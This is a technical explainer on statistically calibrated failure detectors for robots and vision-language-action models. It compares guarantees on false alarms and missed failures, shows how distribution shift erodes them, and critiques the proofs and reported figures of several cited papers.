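These detectors use a score that rises when the robot behaves unusually. They set the alarm threshold using the highest score from each successful run, so that a new successful run sets off the alarm with probability at most α. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* notes that this bound holds even if moments within a run are correlated, as long as whole runs are exchangeable.

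The limit on false alarms holds even if the detector misses every failure, as it could if the robot's camera images and movements all looked normal during failures.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, for example, describes the surgical-robot detector mentioned earlier, which monitors a robot performing four tasks. Two are in simulation (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post), and two are on a real da Vinci Research Kit (pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a shunt). From recent images and the robot's commands, a learned model predicts which images would be normal a moment later. The score is high when the actual image is unlikely under this model.

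For each task, the researchers calibrated one detector for a camera on the robot's wrist and another for a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, using 19 successful runs and α = 5%. They tested both detectors on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones.

| | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed limit on false alarms | 5% | 5% |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 2.5% (2 of 80) | 0% (0 of 80) |
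| Failures detected | 95.6% | 46.2% |
| Detected, failures that occurred naturally | 87.8% | 20.0% |
| Detected, failures that the researchers caused | 98.7% | 56.5% |

The two detectors have the same guarantee, but one misses about 4% of failures and the other misses more than half. The wrist camera probably does better because it captures the contact between the tool and the object up close. A team with only the calibration results could not tell which detector was better.

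The detection rate also varied with the type of failure. Of the 320 failures, 90 occurred naturally and the researchers staged the other 230, for example by opening the gripper, moving the tissue or covering the camera image with simulated blood. With both cameras, the detector caught a larger share of the staged failures. A detection rate measured mostly on staged failures may therefore overstate how often the detector catches a robot's own mistakes.

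The 95.6% also includes only alarms raised at or after the start of a failure. On average, the wrist-camera alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. That may be soon enough to limit the damage from a dropped needle, but the detector does not warn of the drop in advance.

FIPER, the system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tries to predict failures before they happen. It combines two scores, each added up over a short window of recent moments:

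- The observation score measures how unfamiliar the robot's camera images and other inputs are. A small network learns to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights, using only inputs from successful runs. On unfamiliar inputs, its copies are poor.
- The action score measures how undecided the robot's controller is. The controller generates many possible movements for the same situation, and the score is high when these are widely scattered instead of forming a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

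FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are above their thresholds. Requiring both can only remove alarms, so the false-alarm rate stays within the limit for either score alone, but FIPER may miss failures that either score alone would have flagged.

The researchers tested FIPER on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape, and compared three ways of setting the thresholds. A constant threshold uses the highest score in each successful run. A band follows the usual rise and fall of the score during a run and is also calibrated on whole runs. A moment-by-moment threshold is set separately for each moment, so a run has many chances to exceed it, and the guarantee does not cover this method. The table also shows results for alarms that either score alone can trigger.

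| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | constant | 59% | 13% |
| both scores are high | band | 72% | 16% |
| both scores are high | moment by moment | 91–92% | 35% |
| either score is high | constant | 93% | 57% |
| either score is high | band | 98% | 82% |
| either score is high | moment by moment | 100% | 95% |

FIPER's main results use the moment-by-moment threshold with both scores, which detects 92% of failures but also flags about a third of successful runs. With the thresholds its guarantee covers, FIPER misses 28% to 41% of failures. FIPER acknowledges that its guarantee is about recognizing successes, and that one about failures would need failure data.

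Even the covered thresholds had more false alarms than their limits allowed. The researchers averaged their results over limits from 1% to 10%, and the measured rates were 13% and 16%. They point out that the theorem applies only to familiar conditions, while most of their test runs had altered objects or starting positions. They also used the same successful runs to train the observation score and to calibrate it, which breaks the equal-ranks argument. The two real-world tasks had only ten successful runs each for calibration, too few to support a limit below 1/11, or 9.1%, unless the alarm never goes off.

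### Limiting both errors at once

With enough recordings of both successes and failures, a team can limit both missed failures and false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues do this with VLA-TuG, a detector for vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. VLA-TuG is a much smaller network that reads the large model's internal activations at every step and outputs a failure score, with higher scores meaning more danger. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold.

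In each failed run, a label marks the failure time, the earliest moment when the decisive mistake becomes apparent. If no single mistake is visible, the label marks the moment when a human operator would take over. Google's Gemini model assigned these labels from video for about one cent per failed run. Because an alarm after the failure time counts as a miss, the guarantee depends on the failure times Gemini assigned.

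The failure times also help in training. VLA-TuG learns from the part of each failed run before the failure, so it recognizes what leads to a mistake rather than its aftermath. When the researchers trained it on entire failed runs, early detection on familiar tasks dropped by about a quarter across the false-alarm rates they considered.

To set the threshold, they use Learn then Test, a method that treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to be tested. The team chooses a limit on the false-alarm rate and a limit on the miss rate. The procedure then works as follows:

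1. List 181 possible thresholds from lowest to highest.
2. For each threshold, count the false alarms among the successful calibration runs. Calculate the probability of so few false alarms if the true false-alarm rate were exactly at its limit.
3. Do the same for the misses among the failed calibration runs. Keep the larger of the two probabilities as the p-value for this threshold. It is small only if the threshold did clearly better than both limits require.
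4. Start at one of 40 points on the list and move upwards. Accept each threshold whose p-value is at most 0.0025, and stop at the first one that fails. Repeat this from each of the other starting points.
5. Among the accepted thresholds, use the one that caught the most failures in time. If there are none, report that the detector can't meet the limits.

The order of testing makes the procedure valid. A sequence of tests can accept a bad threshold only by accepting the first bad one it reaches, which has a probability of at most 0.0025. With 40 sequences, the chance of accepting any bad threshold is at most 40 × 0.0025, or 10%. The team can therefore be 90% confident that every accepted threshold meets both limits. A single sequence starting from the bottom of the list would be useless, because the lowest thresholds raise the alarm in nearly every run and the first test would fail.

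This is a calibration-conditional guarantee, like that of the umbrella algorithm, and the binomial calculation behind the p-values likewise requires independent runs from one distribution. But the umbrella algorithm limits only one type of error, so it can always meet its limit by raising more alarms. When both types are limited, there may be no threshold that meets both limits.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested the procedure on LIBERO-X, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. They divided the data in 14 ways, and each division had 158 to 209 calibration runs, including 92 to 120 failures and 66 to 90 successes. For each of seven limits on false alarms, they looked for the strictest limit on misses that the procedure could certify in at least half of the divisions. The table gives results for six of these false-alarm limits, measured on new runs of tasks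 that were also in the calibration data.

| Limit on false alarms | Limit on misses | Divisions with a certified threshold | Measured false-alarm rate | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none found | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 85% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 65% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 41.9% |
| 25% | 65% | 8 of 14 | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| 30% | 55% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| 50% | 35% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 15.5% |

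Both limits held in every division with a certified threshold. This is an advance over detectors that limit only one type of error, and a team learns before deployment if its detector is not good enough. But the certified limits are far too loose for a safety system. A team that accepts false alarms in up to 20% of successful runs is assured only that the alarm will miss no more than 65% of failures. Limits of 15% on false alarms and 85% on missed failures guarantee almost nothing, since an alarm that went off at the start of a random 15% of runs would meet both.

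For every limit on false alarms from 15% upwards, between 4 and 7 of the 14 divisions had no certified threshold. This share is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the limits on misses so that at least half of the divisions would succeed. With stricter limits on misses, the procedure would have failed more often.

The measured rates are much lower than the limits because the procedure leaves a large margin. With 66 successful calibration runs, a threshold can pass the test for a 10% limit only if it caused no false alarms. Even one would give a p-value of 0.8%, above the 0.25% cutoff. For a 20% limit, it can have caused at most four false alarms, or 6%. Part of this margin comes from searching from 40 starting points. A team that tested a single threshold at the full 10% level could allow three false alarms in 66 runs and still certify a 10% limit.

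Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrated VLA-TuG in the usual way, on the highest score of each successful run. This always gave a threshold, but the measured false-alarm rate was within its limit in only 57% to 71% of the divisions. They warn that such methods can give a false sense of safety. But the result is about what a marginal guarantee allows. Averaged over the 14 divisions, the false-alarm rate was 9.3% for a limit of 10%, 19.2% for 20% and 46.1% for 50%, so the usual method did control the average, as its theorem guarantees. It also caught more failures in time than Learn then Test. At the 20% limit it missed 27% of them, compared with 42% for Learn then Test, because its false-alarm rate was closer to the limit.

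The two certified limits together also give a lower limit on the share of alarms that are real. For the six false-alarm limits that could be certified, it ranged from 58% to 71%. These figures are high mainly because about 58% of the runs failed. With limits of 15% on false alarms and 85% on missed failures, the guaranteed share of real alarms is 58%, the same as the share of runs that fail, so an alarm is not guaranteed to be informative. If only 5% of runs failed, limits of 20% on false alarms and 65% on missed failures would guarantee only that 8% of alarms are real. With the error rates measured at those limits, the share would be about 23%.

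Certifying stricter limits takes many more recordings. The researchers also collected 399 runs of eight tasks on a real robot arm, but 254 of them failed. Each calibration therefore had only 12 to 14 successful runs, too few to certify a 30% limit even for a threshold that raised no false alarms. Certifying a 5% limit on both errors requires at least 117 successful runs without a false alarm and 117 failed runs with an alarm in time, all at the same threshold. A team that used other data to pick one threshold in advance would need only 45 of each for the same 90% confidence.

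## When the environment or its dynamics change

The certified limits on VLA-TuG's errors, like every other guarantee so far, hold only if the cases a robot meets in deployment come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The distribution in deployment can change when roads freeze, warehouses get new stock or engineers update controllers. Whether the bound on unflagged failures still holds depends on how the change affects the failures.

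### Which changes matter

In an invented version of the driver alert, forecast gaps average 10 metres for dangerous encounters and 25 metres for harmless ones. The gaps in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 metres. A threshold of 18.2 metres flags 95% of the dangerous encounters and 9% of the harmless ones. The table shows what happens to this alarm when one thing changes and the threshold stays the same.

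| Change | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% |
| Dangerous encounters become three times as common | 5% | 9% |
| Harmless cars pass 5 metres closer, as in narrow streets | 5% | 36% |
| Forecasts become 5 metres too hopeful, as on ice | 26% | 1% |
| Forecasts become 5 metres too cautious | 0.4% | 36% |

The bound on the miss rate still holds when failures become more or less frequent, because Algorithm 1 of Luo and colleagues calibrates only on failures. But at a 5% miss rate, tripling the number of failures also triples the number that go unflagged. Failures also probably rarely become more common without changing in kind. Heavier traffic, for example, brings more dangerous encounters, but it may also bring more chain braking, which is harder to forecast.

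A change in the safe cases alone affects only false alarms. In narrow streets, four times as many harmless cars set off the alarm, but it still goes off in 95% of dangerous encounters. The extra false alarms may lead drivers to ignore it.

On ice, a forecaster trained on dry roads overestimates how well cars can brake, and therefore the closest gap between them. Dangerous encounters now score 15 metres on average, and 26% score above the threshold, so the system doesn't flag them. The scores of harmless encounters also rise, which cuts the false-alarm rate from 9% to 1%. The system would therefore seem to a driver to work better than before, even though it misses five times as many dangerous encounters.

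The robot's inputs can also change a great deal without making it less safe. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a small neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. In many settings, the cart moved very differently than it had in training, yet the pole stayed up. Changes in mass did little damage on average, but stronger gravity and some pole lengths made the controller perform worse.

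### How much a shift can cost

Feldman and colleagues point out that new starting positions or new dynamics affect their alarm's miss rate only if they change the distribution of failures. If the quadcopter starts farther from the obstacles but hits them in the same way, the bound on the miss rate still holds.

They measure the shift by d, the total variation distance between the failure distributions during recording and in service (the most that the probability of any one event can change). With N recorded failures and a target of ε, the miss rate is at most

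ε + N/(N + 1) · (2d − d²).

The formula comes from the equal-ranks argument, which holds only if the new failure is interchangeable with each recorded one. After a shift, swapping the new failure with a recorded one puts both in the wrong place, which can change a probability by at most 1 − (1 − d)², or 2d − d². The factor N/(N + 1) appears because the new failure has N + 1 possible places, and one of them is its own, which requires no swap.

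With 25 recorded failures, a 5% target and d = 0.1, the limit is 23%. So a shift that changes no probability by more than 10 percentage points could, as far as this formula goes, more than quadruple the miss rate. (The theorem in the article has its inequality the wrong way round, as an upper limit on the share of failures that the alarm catches. The proof in the appendix derives a lower limit, which is what a safety guarantee needs.)

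A shorter argument shows that the miss rate, averaged over calibration sets, is at most ε + d, or 15% in this example. Once the team has calibrated the alarm, missing the next failure is a single event, and by the definition of d its probability can rise by at most d. This limit is lower than Feldman and colleagues' whenever d is below 1 − 1/N, which is 0.96 for 25 failures. Sinha and colleagues' bound for the taxiing aircraft has the same form.

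Even the better limit is pessimistic. In the ice example, d is 0.38, so the limit ε + d is 43%, while the actual miss rate is 26%. A team would also have to estimate d, which takes a good number of failures from the new conditions, and a team that had those could calibrate on them directly.

Giving the alarm less information can make d smaller. For example, Feldman and colleagues note that a change in the quadcopter's crash speeds doesn't affect an alarm that uses only its position. In general, processing the states before comparing them can reduce d but never increase it. However, the processing may also remove what distinguishes failures from safe states, in which case the bound would still hold but there would be many false alarms.

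### Collisions with the other pillars

Feldman and colleagues tested the effect of a shift in starting position, using the simulated quadcopter that has to cross a room with obstacles its controller doesn't know about. A quadcopter that starts in the upper half of the room tends to hit the upper pillars, and one that starts in the lower half tends to hit the lower ones. They built three alarms, each from 25 collisions and with a 5% target. Upper starts made up half of the recordings for the first alarm, a quarter for the second and none for the third. The researchers then tested each alarm under five mixes of starts, from all lower to all upper, with 100 runs per test and ten repetitions.

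The miss rate stayed near 5% under every mix for the first two alarms, but rose sharply for the third as upper starts became more common.

| Upper starts when recording | Upper starts in service | Limit from Feldman and colleagues' formula | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 77% | near 5% |
| 25% | 100% | 95% | near 5% |
| 0% | 50% | 77% | far above 5% |

The first two rows also show which way the misprinted inequality should point. As printed, it would require the alarm to miss at least 77% of these failures in the first row and 95% in the second.

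Total variation is a poor measure for this kind of shift because it treats a failure that has become more common like one that has never occurred before. Suppose a quarter of the recorded failures are upper collisions and the alarm misses 5% of all failures. Even if every miss is an upper collision, the alarm misses 5/25, or 20%, of upper collisions. If all failures in service are upper collisions, the average miss rate is then at most 20%, not 95%. For the alarm with an even mix, the limit is 10%. In general, if no kind of failure's share of the total grows by more than a factor of c, the average miss rate is at most cε.

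For a kind of failure absent from the recordings, c is infinite and this limit disappears. Feldman and colleagues call their formula fairly tight in that case, though not exact. If half of all failures are of an unrecorded kind and the alarm misses all of them, the overall miss rate is about 53%, while the formula gives 77%.

A team deciding what to record needs at least some examples of each kind of failure, but the recordings don't have to match how often each kind occurs in service, which the team probably can't predict. Forcing rare kinds of failure in a simulator is therefore worthwhile even if the resulting mix is unrealistic.

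A shift can also come from the people who label the runs. If two observers disagree about what is unsafe, the failures they label come from different distributions. Feldman and colleagues suggest fitting a separate alarm to each observer's failures and checking whether it catches about the intended share of the other's. If both alarms pass this check, the team can pool the data. Otherwise, the team can run both alarms and warn when either goes off, which keeps the miss rate within the target for both observers but adds false alarms.

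### When the robot acts on its own warnings

The most obvious use of an alarm zone is to have the robot avoid it. Feldman and colleagues tried this with the same quadcopter, using an alarm built from 25 collisions and set to a 10% target. They tested four changes to the controller, with 50 runs for each.

| Controller | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Avoids the alarm zone | 32% |
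| Pays a moderate penalty for entering the alarm zone | 30% |
| Takes the action that a learned risk model rates safest when risk is high | 50% |
| Switches to a recorded safe path when its plan enters the alarm zone | 14% |

Avoiding the zone prevented some collisions, but nearly a third of runs still ended in one. The zone was guaranteed to contain, on average, at least 90% of the *original* controller's failure states. A controller that never enters the zone can only collide outside it, where there is no alarm, so the miss rate rises from at most 10% to practically 100%. In the simulation, the quadcopter curved away from the middle of the obstacles and hit their corners instead, where the alarm had few or no recorded collisions.

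The learned risk model had almost no effect. It predicted low risk for runs that ended in collisions, and Feldman and colleagues suspect that its predictions were wrong for unfamiliar states and actions that the controller had found. The original version of this method collected several hundred failures and kept improving the model as the robot practised, whereas here the model had only 25 failures to learn from.

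The approach with the lowest collision rate works differently:

1. The original controller flies as usual and plans several steps ahead.
2. If any planned state lies in the alarm zone, the quadcopter switches to a backup controller, which steers towards the nearest recorded safe path and treats the alarm zone as an obstacle.
3. Once the quadcopter is close to that path and has passed the time of the predicted problem, or after a maximum time, the original controller takes over again.

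As with the taxiing aircraft, nothing changes before the first alarm, so the alarm is still calibrated at that point. The guarantee does not cover what happens after the switch to the backup. If the backup saved every run with an alarm, the collision rate would be at most 10% of 52%, or 5.2%, which is two or three collisions in 50 runs, but there were seven. In a larger comparison, with 500 runs for each of ten targets, Feldman and colleagues found collision rates roughly in line with this calculation, while the other three methods improved little or not at all as the target was lowered.

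Feldman and colleagues also tested this method on a real quadcopter. One of them watched 100 simulated flights through a copy of the test room and stopped 52, for example because the quadcopter tried to fly under a table or through a ladder. In 30 real flights, the modified controller avoided some of this behavior. But the real quadcopter sometimes entered states that would set off the alarm, which did not happen with the modified controller in simulation. They attribute this to differences between the simulated and the real aircraft, such as errors in estimating its position.

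Retraining the controller causes the same kind of shift, though usually a milder one. If the new version no longer makes the recorded mistakes, the recorded failures no longer represent the ones it still makes.

### Robust and adaptive calibration

*Robust calibration* assumes a limit on the size of the shift and leaves a margin for it. If the limit on total variation is 0.03, meaning that no probability changes by more than 3 percentage points, an alarm calibrated for a 2% miss rate will miss at most 5% of failures in service. Calibrating for 2% requires 49 recorded failures, compared with 19 for 5%. The assumed limit must be smaller than the target miss rate in service, because the alarm is calibrated for the difference between them.

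*Adaptive calibration*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, requires no assumption about the shift. It repeatedly compares past decisions with their outcomes and becomes more conservative after each error.

Lin and colleagues compared the two in a collision monitor for simulated cars. From a car's last five positions, speeds and headings, a neural network predicts the next five. The surrogate score is the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus the required minimum distance, and the alarm goes off when this score is below a margin C. The adaptive version sets C as follows:

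1. Five steps after each prediction, compare the score with the true value. If the prediction was too hopeful by more than C, count an error, e = 1. Otherwise e = 0.
2. Update a working error level δₜ by adding γ(δ − e), where δ is the target error rate and γ controls the speed of adjustment.
3. Set C so that it covers a share 1 − δₜ of the overestimates seen so far.

Lin and colleagues used δ = 10% and γ = 0.005. Each error then lowers δₜ by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the margin, and each step without an error raises it by 0.05 points. These changes cancel out when one step in ten is an error.

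The proof is short. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the average error rate is δ + (δ₁ − δₜ₊₁)/(γT), where δ₁ is the first working level and δₜ₊₁ here is the last one. The working level can't fall below −γ, because once it is negative the alarm goes off at every step and there are no more errors. Starting from δ₁ = δ, the average error rate is therefore at most

δ + (δ + γ)/(γT),

which is 10% + 21/T with these settings. This holds for any sequence of events, however strange. But over 200 steps, the longest run in one of the tests, the limit is still 20.5%, and it takes 2,100 steps to come within one percentage point of the target.

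The more serious weakness for a warning system is that the average includes all steps, most of which are safe. If 5% of steps precede a violation of the minimum distance, the monitor could miss all of them and still keep its error rate below 10%. Updating δₜ only after failures would give a bound on misses, but T would then be the number of failures, and the same settings would require 2,100 of them.

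Both versions of the monitor also assume perfect knowledge of the car's state, the map and the obstacles. The adaptive version has to observe what would have happened without an alarm. That was possible here because the simulated car did not respond to alarms, but if a car brakes after an alarm, that outcome can't be observed.

### Missing sensor rays and extra traffic

Lin and colleagues tested the monitors on a model racing car in a square hallway and on a larger car on a two-lane track. To change the conditions, they removed 5 of the 21 rays from the hallway car's laser distance sensor, added noise to that sensor, and put up to five other cars on a track where the controller had trained with one. The table gives the share of violations that each monitor missed and its average lead time, which can be at most five steps.

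| Calibration | Missing rays | Sensor noise | More traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52%, 2.9 steps | 21%, 4.0 steps | 18%, 4.2 steps |
| Ordinary conformal | 44%, 3.1 steps | 10%, 4.5 steps | 10%, 4.5 steps |
| Robust | 55%, 2.8 steps | 37%, 3.6 steps | 23%, 4.1 steps |
| Adaptive | 44%, 3.1 steps | 4%, 4.8 steps | 3%, 4.9 steps |
| Adaptive, with retrained forecasters | 6%, 4.8 steps | 2%, 4.9 steps | 2%, 4.9 steps |

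Adaptive calibration did well with noise and traffic but raised more false alarms. With noise, 61% of its alarms were real, compared with 79% for ordinary calibration. In traffic, 54% were real, compared with 67%. The weakness described above appeared in the test with missing rays, where adaptive calibration missed 44% of violations, no better than ordinary calibration, even though its average error rate over all steps stayed within its bound.

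Retraining brought the misses down to 6%. The system collects situations where the forecast was badly wrong, groups similar ones and trains an additional forecaster for each group. It then chooses the forecaster that best fits the current situation. In the test with missing rays, runs with crashes counted four times as much in training as runs without. So the improvement comes only after the car has crashed under the new conditions, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

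Robust calibration missed more violations than ordinary calibration in every setting, which is odd because it should never use a smaller margin on the same data and so should miss fewer. Lin and colleagues attribute its failure to the size of the shift. They assumed limits of 0.08 in the hallway and 0.03 on the track, but estimated actual distances of 0.17 to 0.25 and 0.31 to 0.45, respectively. Even under unchanged conditions, their estimates were 0.14 and 0.16. Both are above the 10% error target, which would rule out robust calibration altogether.

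Part of those last two distances may be sampling noise, because two small samples from one distribution rarely look identical. The shift also can't explain the results. Under unchanged conditions in the hallway, the robust margin covered only 41% of cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary margin, but a distance of 0.14 could reduce coverage from 90% to 76% at worst. The implementation probably had a mistake, so the test is weak evidence against robust calibration itself. A harder problem for robust calibration, as for every bound based on d, is that a team has to know how large the shift can be before it happens.

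### Recording under changed conditions

A team can also deliberately introduce likely changes while recording runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language-action models. It builds on SAFE, a detector that uses such a model's internal activations and sets its threshold from successful runs. *SAFECAST* adds runs with distracting objects in view, reworded instructions, or both, and uses them to train the detector and set its threshold.

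They tested it under shifts beyond these additions, including new objects and tasks, different lighting and changed starting positions. The table compares F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. Each score is an average over nine false-alarm targets, from 10% to 90%.

| Robot model | Always raise the alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
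|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π₀, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE with all four. But for π₀ on the real arm, raising the alarm in every run would have scored higher than either detector. At a false-alarm target of 10%, SAFECAST scored 0.30 there, which means it caught roughly a fifth of the failures. Only 23 successful runs were available to set the threshold, nine of them under changed conditions.

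When Rajaprakash and colleagues added all the changes they had tried, such as new lighting and table textures, the detector generally did worse than with distracting objects and reworded instructions alone. They also say that the method does not restore a formal guarantee. For thresholds set on successful runs, such a guarantee would limit only false alarms. In the pillar test, a few recorded examples of each kind of failure were enough to keep the miss rate near its target, which suggests that the same idea should work better for an alarm calibrated on failures.

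### VLA-TuG on new tasks

VLA-TuG certifies limits on both error rates before deployment. Podolinsky and colleagues tested it on tasks that were in neither its training nor its calibration data. Some could use familiar skills, some combined familiar elements in a new way, and some needed an entirely new skill.

| Limit on false alarms | Limit on misses | False-alarm rate, new tasks | Miss rate, new tasks | False-alarm limit held | Miss limit held |
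|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 9.8% | 72.9% | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 65% | 15.5% | 63.0% | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 65% | 22.7% | 50.8% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 55% | 24.5% | 49.4% | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 45% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 35% | 59.2% | 22.4% | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last two columns count only the data splits for which the procedure found a threshold. On familiar tasks, both limits had held in all of them.

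Podolinsky and colleagues write in their abstract that the bounds on misses and false alarms stayed valid in up to 86% of runs on new tasks. In their list of contributions, they apply the 86% only to the false-alarm limit, which the detailed results confirm. The figure comes from the 15% and 30% rows, where the false-alarm limit held in 6 of 7 divisions, but the limit on misses held in only 5 and 4, respectively. They don't report how often both limits held at once, but the share can't be higher than 75%, the figure for each limit in the 25% row. All of these percentages are rough because there are so few divisions and several use the same new tasks.

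They contrast the 86% with at most 21% for detectors calibrated in the usual way, on successful runs. The 21% applies to thresholds based on the highest score in each run, at false-alarm limits of 15% and above. At the same limits, the usual approach reached 29% with a threshold that varies during the run. At a 10% limit, the highest-score version held in 50% of divisions and the varying version in 36%, while VLA-TuG's procedure could certify nothing.

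VLA-TuG's limits hold more often mainly because its procedure leaves a large margin on familiar tasks, and the shift uses up only part of it. With a 20% limit, its false-alarm rate rose from 10.4% on familiar tasks to 15.5% on new ones. With the usual calibration and a 10% limit, the rate rose from 9.3% to 15.6%, which exceeded the limit. The two alarms still performed almost identically on new tasks, where VLA-TuG missed 63% of failures and the usual calibration missed 65%. A team that expects a shift could therefore get much the same protection with the usual calibration by setting a stricter limit than it needs.

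A margin doesn't help when the score stops separating failures from successes. Podolinsky and colleagues measure this separation on a scale where a perfect detector scores 100 and random alarms would score about 20. The measure counts only alarms that come in time and covers false-alarm rates up to 40%. VLA-TuG scored 68 on familiar tasks and 39 on tasks that needed a new skill. On a real robot arm, it scored 48 on familiar tasks and 26 on new ones. At 26, a new threshold would only trade misses for false alarms.

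## Detecting change from how recent inputs look

On new tasks, VLA-TuG's limits failed in some of the data splits, and an operator would have learned this only by counting errors afterwards. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that can detect such a change from the robot's inputs alone, such as its camera images, without recorded failures or labels. It relies on the idea that if a classifier can tell recent inputs from older ones, something has changed.

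The detector is guaranteed to have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, meaning an alarm when nothing has changed. The guarantee does not limit how often the detector misses a change. Luo and colleagues point out that no detector can be guaranteed to find every change by a given time unless it raises alarms constantly, because a change can be too small to detect in any reasonable amount of data.

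### Guessing which input is newer

The detector uses only one input from each run, for example one randomly chosen image, because images from the same run are correlated.

1. Divide the inputs from the original runs into three sets: a random selection to hold back, older inputs, and more recent inputs.
2. Show a small neural network pairs made of one older and one more recent input, in random order, and train it to pick the more recent one. The order of recording supplies the right answers.
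3. After each new run, pair its input with a randomly chosen held-back input. The network guesses which of the two is newer.
4. Raise a running total M if the guess is right and lower it if the guess is wrong. If M reaches 100, raise the alarm.
5. Add the new input to the set of more recent ones, train the network a little further, and return to step 3 for the next run.

The retraining in step 5 lets the network learn to recognize a change that began only after deployment. Each update took less than two seconds on a laptop.

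### From coin flips to an alarm

If nothing has changed, the new input and the held-back one could equally well have come in the other order. The network's guess is then right with probability one half, however good the network is. After n guesses, of which S were right, the total is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n.

Every guess multiplies the denominator by about 1.86, and a right guess also multiplies the numerator by e, about 2.72. A right guess therefore multiplies M by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. These average to 1, so if each guess is a fair coin flip, M has no upward drift and is a test martingale. M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes 46% of what he has on every flip.

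By Doob's inequality, a test martingale reaches a level C with probability at most 1/C. If a gambler could turn one dollar into a hundred more than 1% of the time, he would end up with more than a dollar on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The threshold of 100 therefore limits the probability of reaching it to 1% over the whole deployment, however many runs that includes. With fair flips the actual probability is about 0.8%, because M usually lands somewhat above 100 when it crosses.

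Twelve right guesses in a row bring M to 95, and the thirteenth brings it to 140, so the alarm can't come before the thirteenth run. One wrong guess delays it to run 15, and two delay it to run 18. The detector is therefore unsuitable for a sudden danger within a run. A large fleet can collect 13 runs in minutes, but a single robot can detect a change in time only if the change is gradual enough for it to complete that many runs.

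M also tends to grow only if the network guesses right more than 62% of the time, so beating chance isn't enough. A right guess adds 0.38 to the natural logarithm of M and a wrong one subtracts 0.62, so one of each multiplies M by 0.79. A network that is right 60% of the time has found a real difference between old and new inputs, but M will tend to shrink and the alarm may never go off.

### A gap in the proof

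Luo and colleagues prove the 1% limit in two steps. Lemma 1 shows that each guess is right with probability one half if nothing has changed. Lemma 2 states that M is a martingale for any exchangeable sequence of such coin flips.

Lemma 1 is correct for each guess taken alone, but Lemma 2 is false. Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides whether all the guesses are right or all are wrong. Each guess is right with probability one half, and the sequence is exchangeable because reordering identical results changes nothing. But with probability one half all the guesses are right and M passes 100 on the thirteenth, so the probability of a false alarm is 50%.

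The proof mishandles a hidden bias that the flips may share. It is right that the flips are independent once this bias is known. But it then averages over the bias without accounting for what the earlier flips show about it, even though a long run of correct guesses is strong evidence that the next one will be correct too.

A different formula for M would not fix the lemma. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) prove that a nonnegative total computed from a sequence of coin flips can never increase if, under every exchangeable distribution, it has no upward drift given all the flips so far. M increases after every right guess, so it cannot meet that condition.

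The 1% limit requires each guess to be a fair coin flip *given everything that came before*, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. This is true if the detector uses each held-back input only once, because swapping the new input with a fresh held-back one then leaves the training data and all the earlier pairs as they were. If nothing has changed, both arrangements are equally probable, and the network is right in exactly one of them. If the held-back input has already appeared in an earlier pair, the swap alters that pair too, and the argument fails.

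### Did the experiments reuse held-back inputs?

The procedure draws a held-back input at random for each new run, and no step removes it afterwards. In one experiment Luo and colleagues held back a third of the original inputs. If they did the same in the others, the numbers were:

| Experiment | Original runs | Inputs held back | New runs available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, day to night | 639 | 213 | 361 |
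| Aircraft, tilted camera | 200 | about 67 | 200 |
| Aircraft, no change | 200 | about 67 | 200 |
| Free-flying robot | 30 | about 10 | 30 until failure |

Every experiment had more new runs than held-back inputs, so a trial that ran to the end had to reuse some inputs. In the day-to-night experiment, the alarm usually came long before the 213 images ran out, although 14 random draws from 213 images repeat at least one about a third of the time. The trials without a change, which are meant to confirm the 1% limit, mostly ran through all 200 new runs.

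Reusing held-back images can cause false alarms. Suppose there is only one held-back image, and the network always picks the darker image as the newer one. If the held-back image is brighter than 80% of ordinary images, the network will be right 80% of the time, and M will grow even though nothing has changed. M will grow for any held-back image brighter than 62% of ordinary images, so the probability of an eventual false alarm is at least 38%.

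With more held-back images, the bright and dark ones largely cancel out. For 67 images, this network's accuracy under unchanged conditions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points around 50%. By a rough calculation, the probability of a false alarm is about 2% instead of 0.8%. For ten images, the standard deviation is 9 points, and the accuracy would be above 62% in about 9% of cases. Retraining probably reduces this effect, because the network doesn't keep relying on the same feature.

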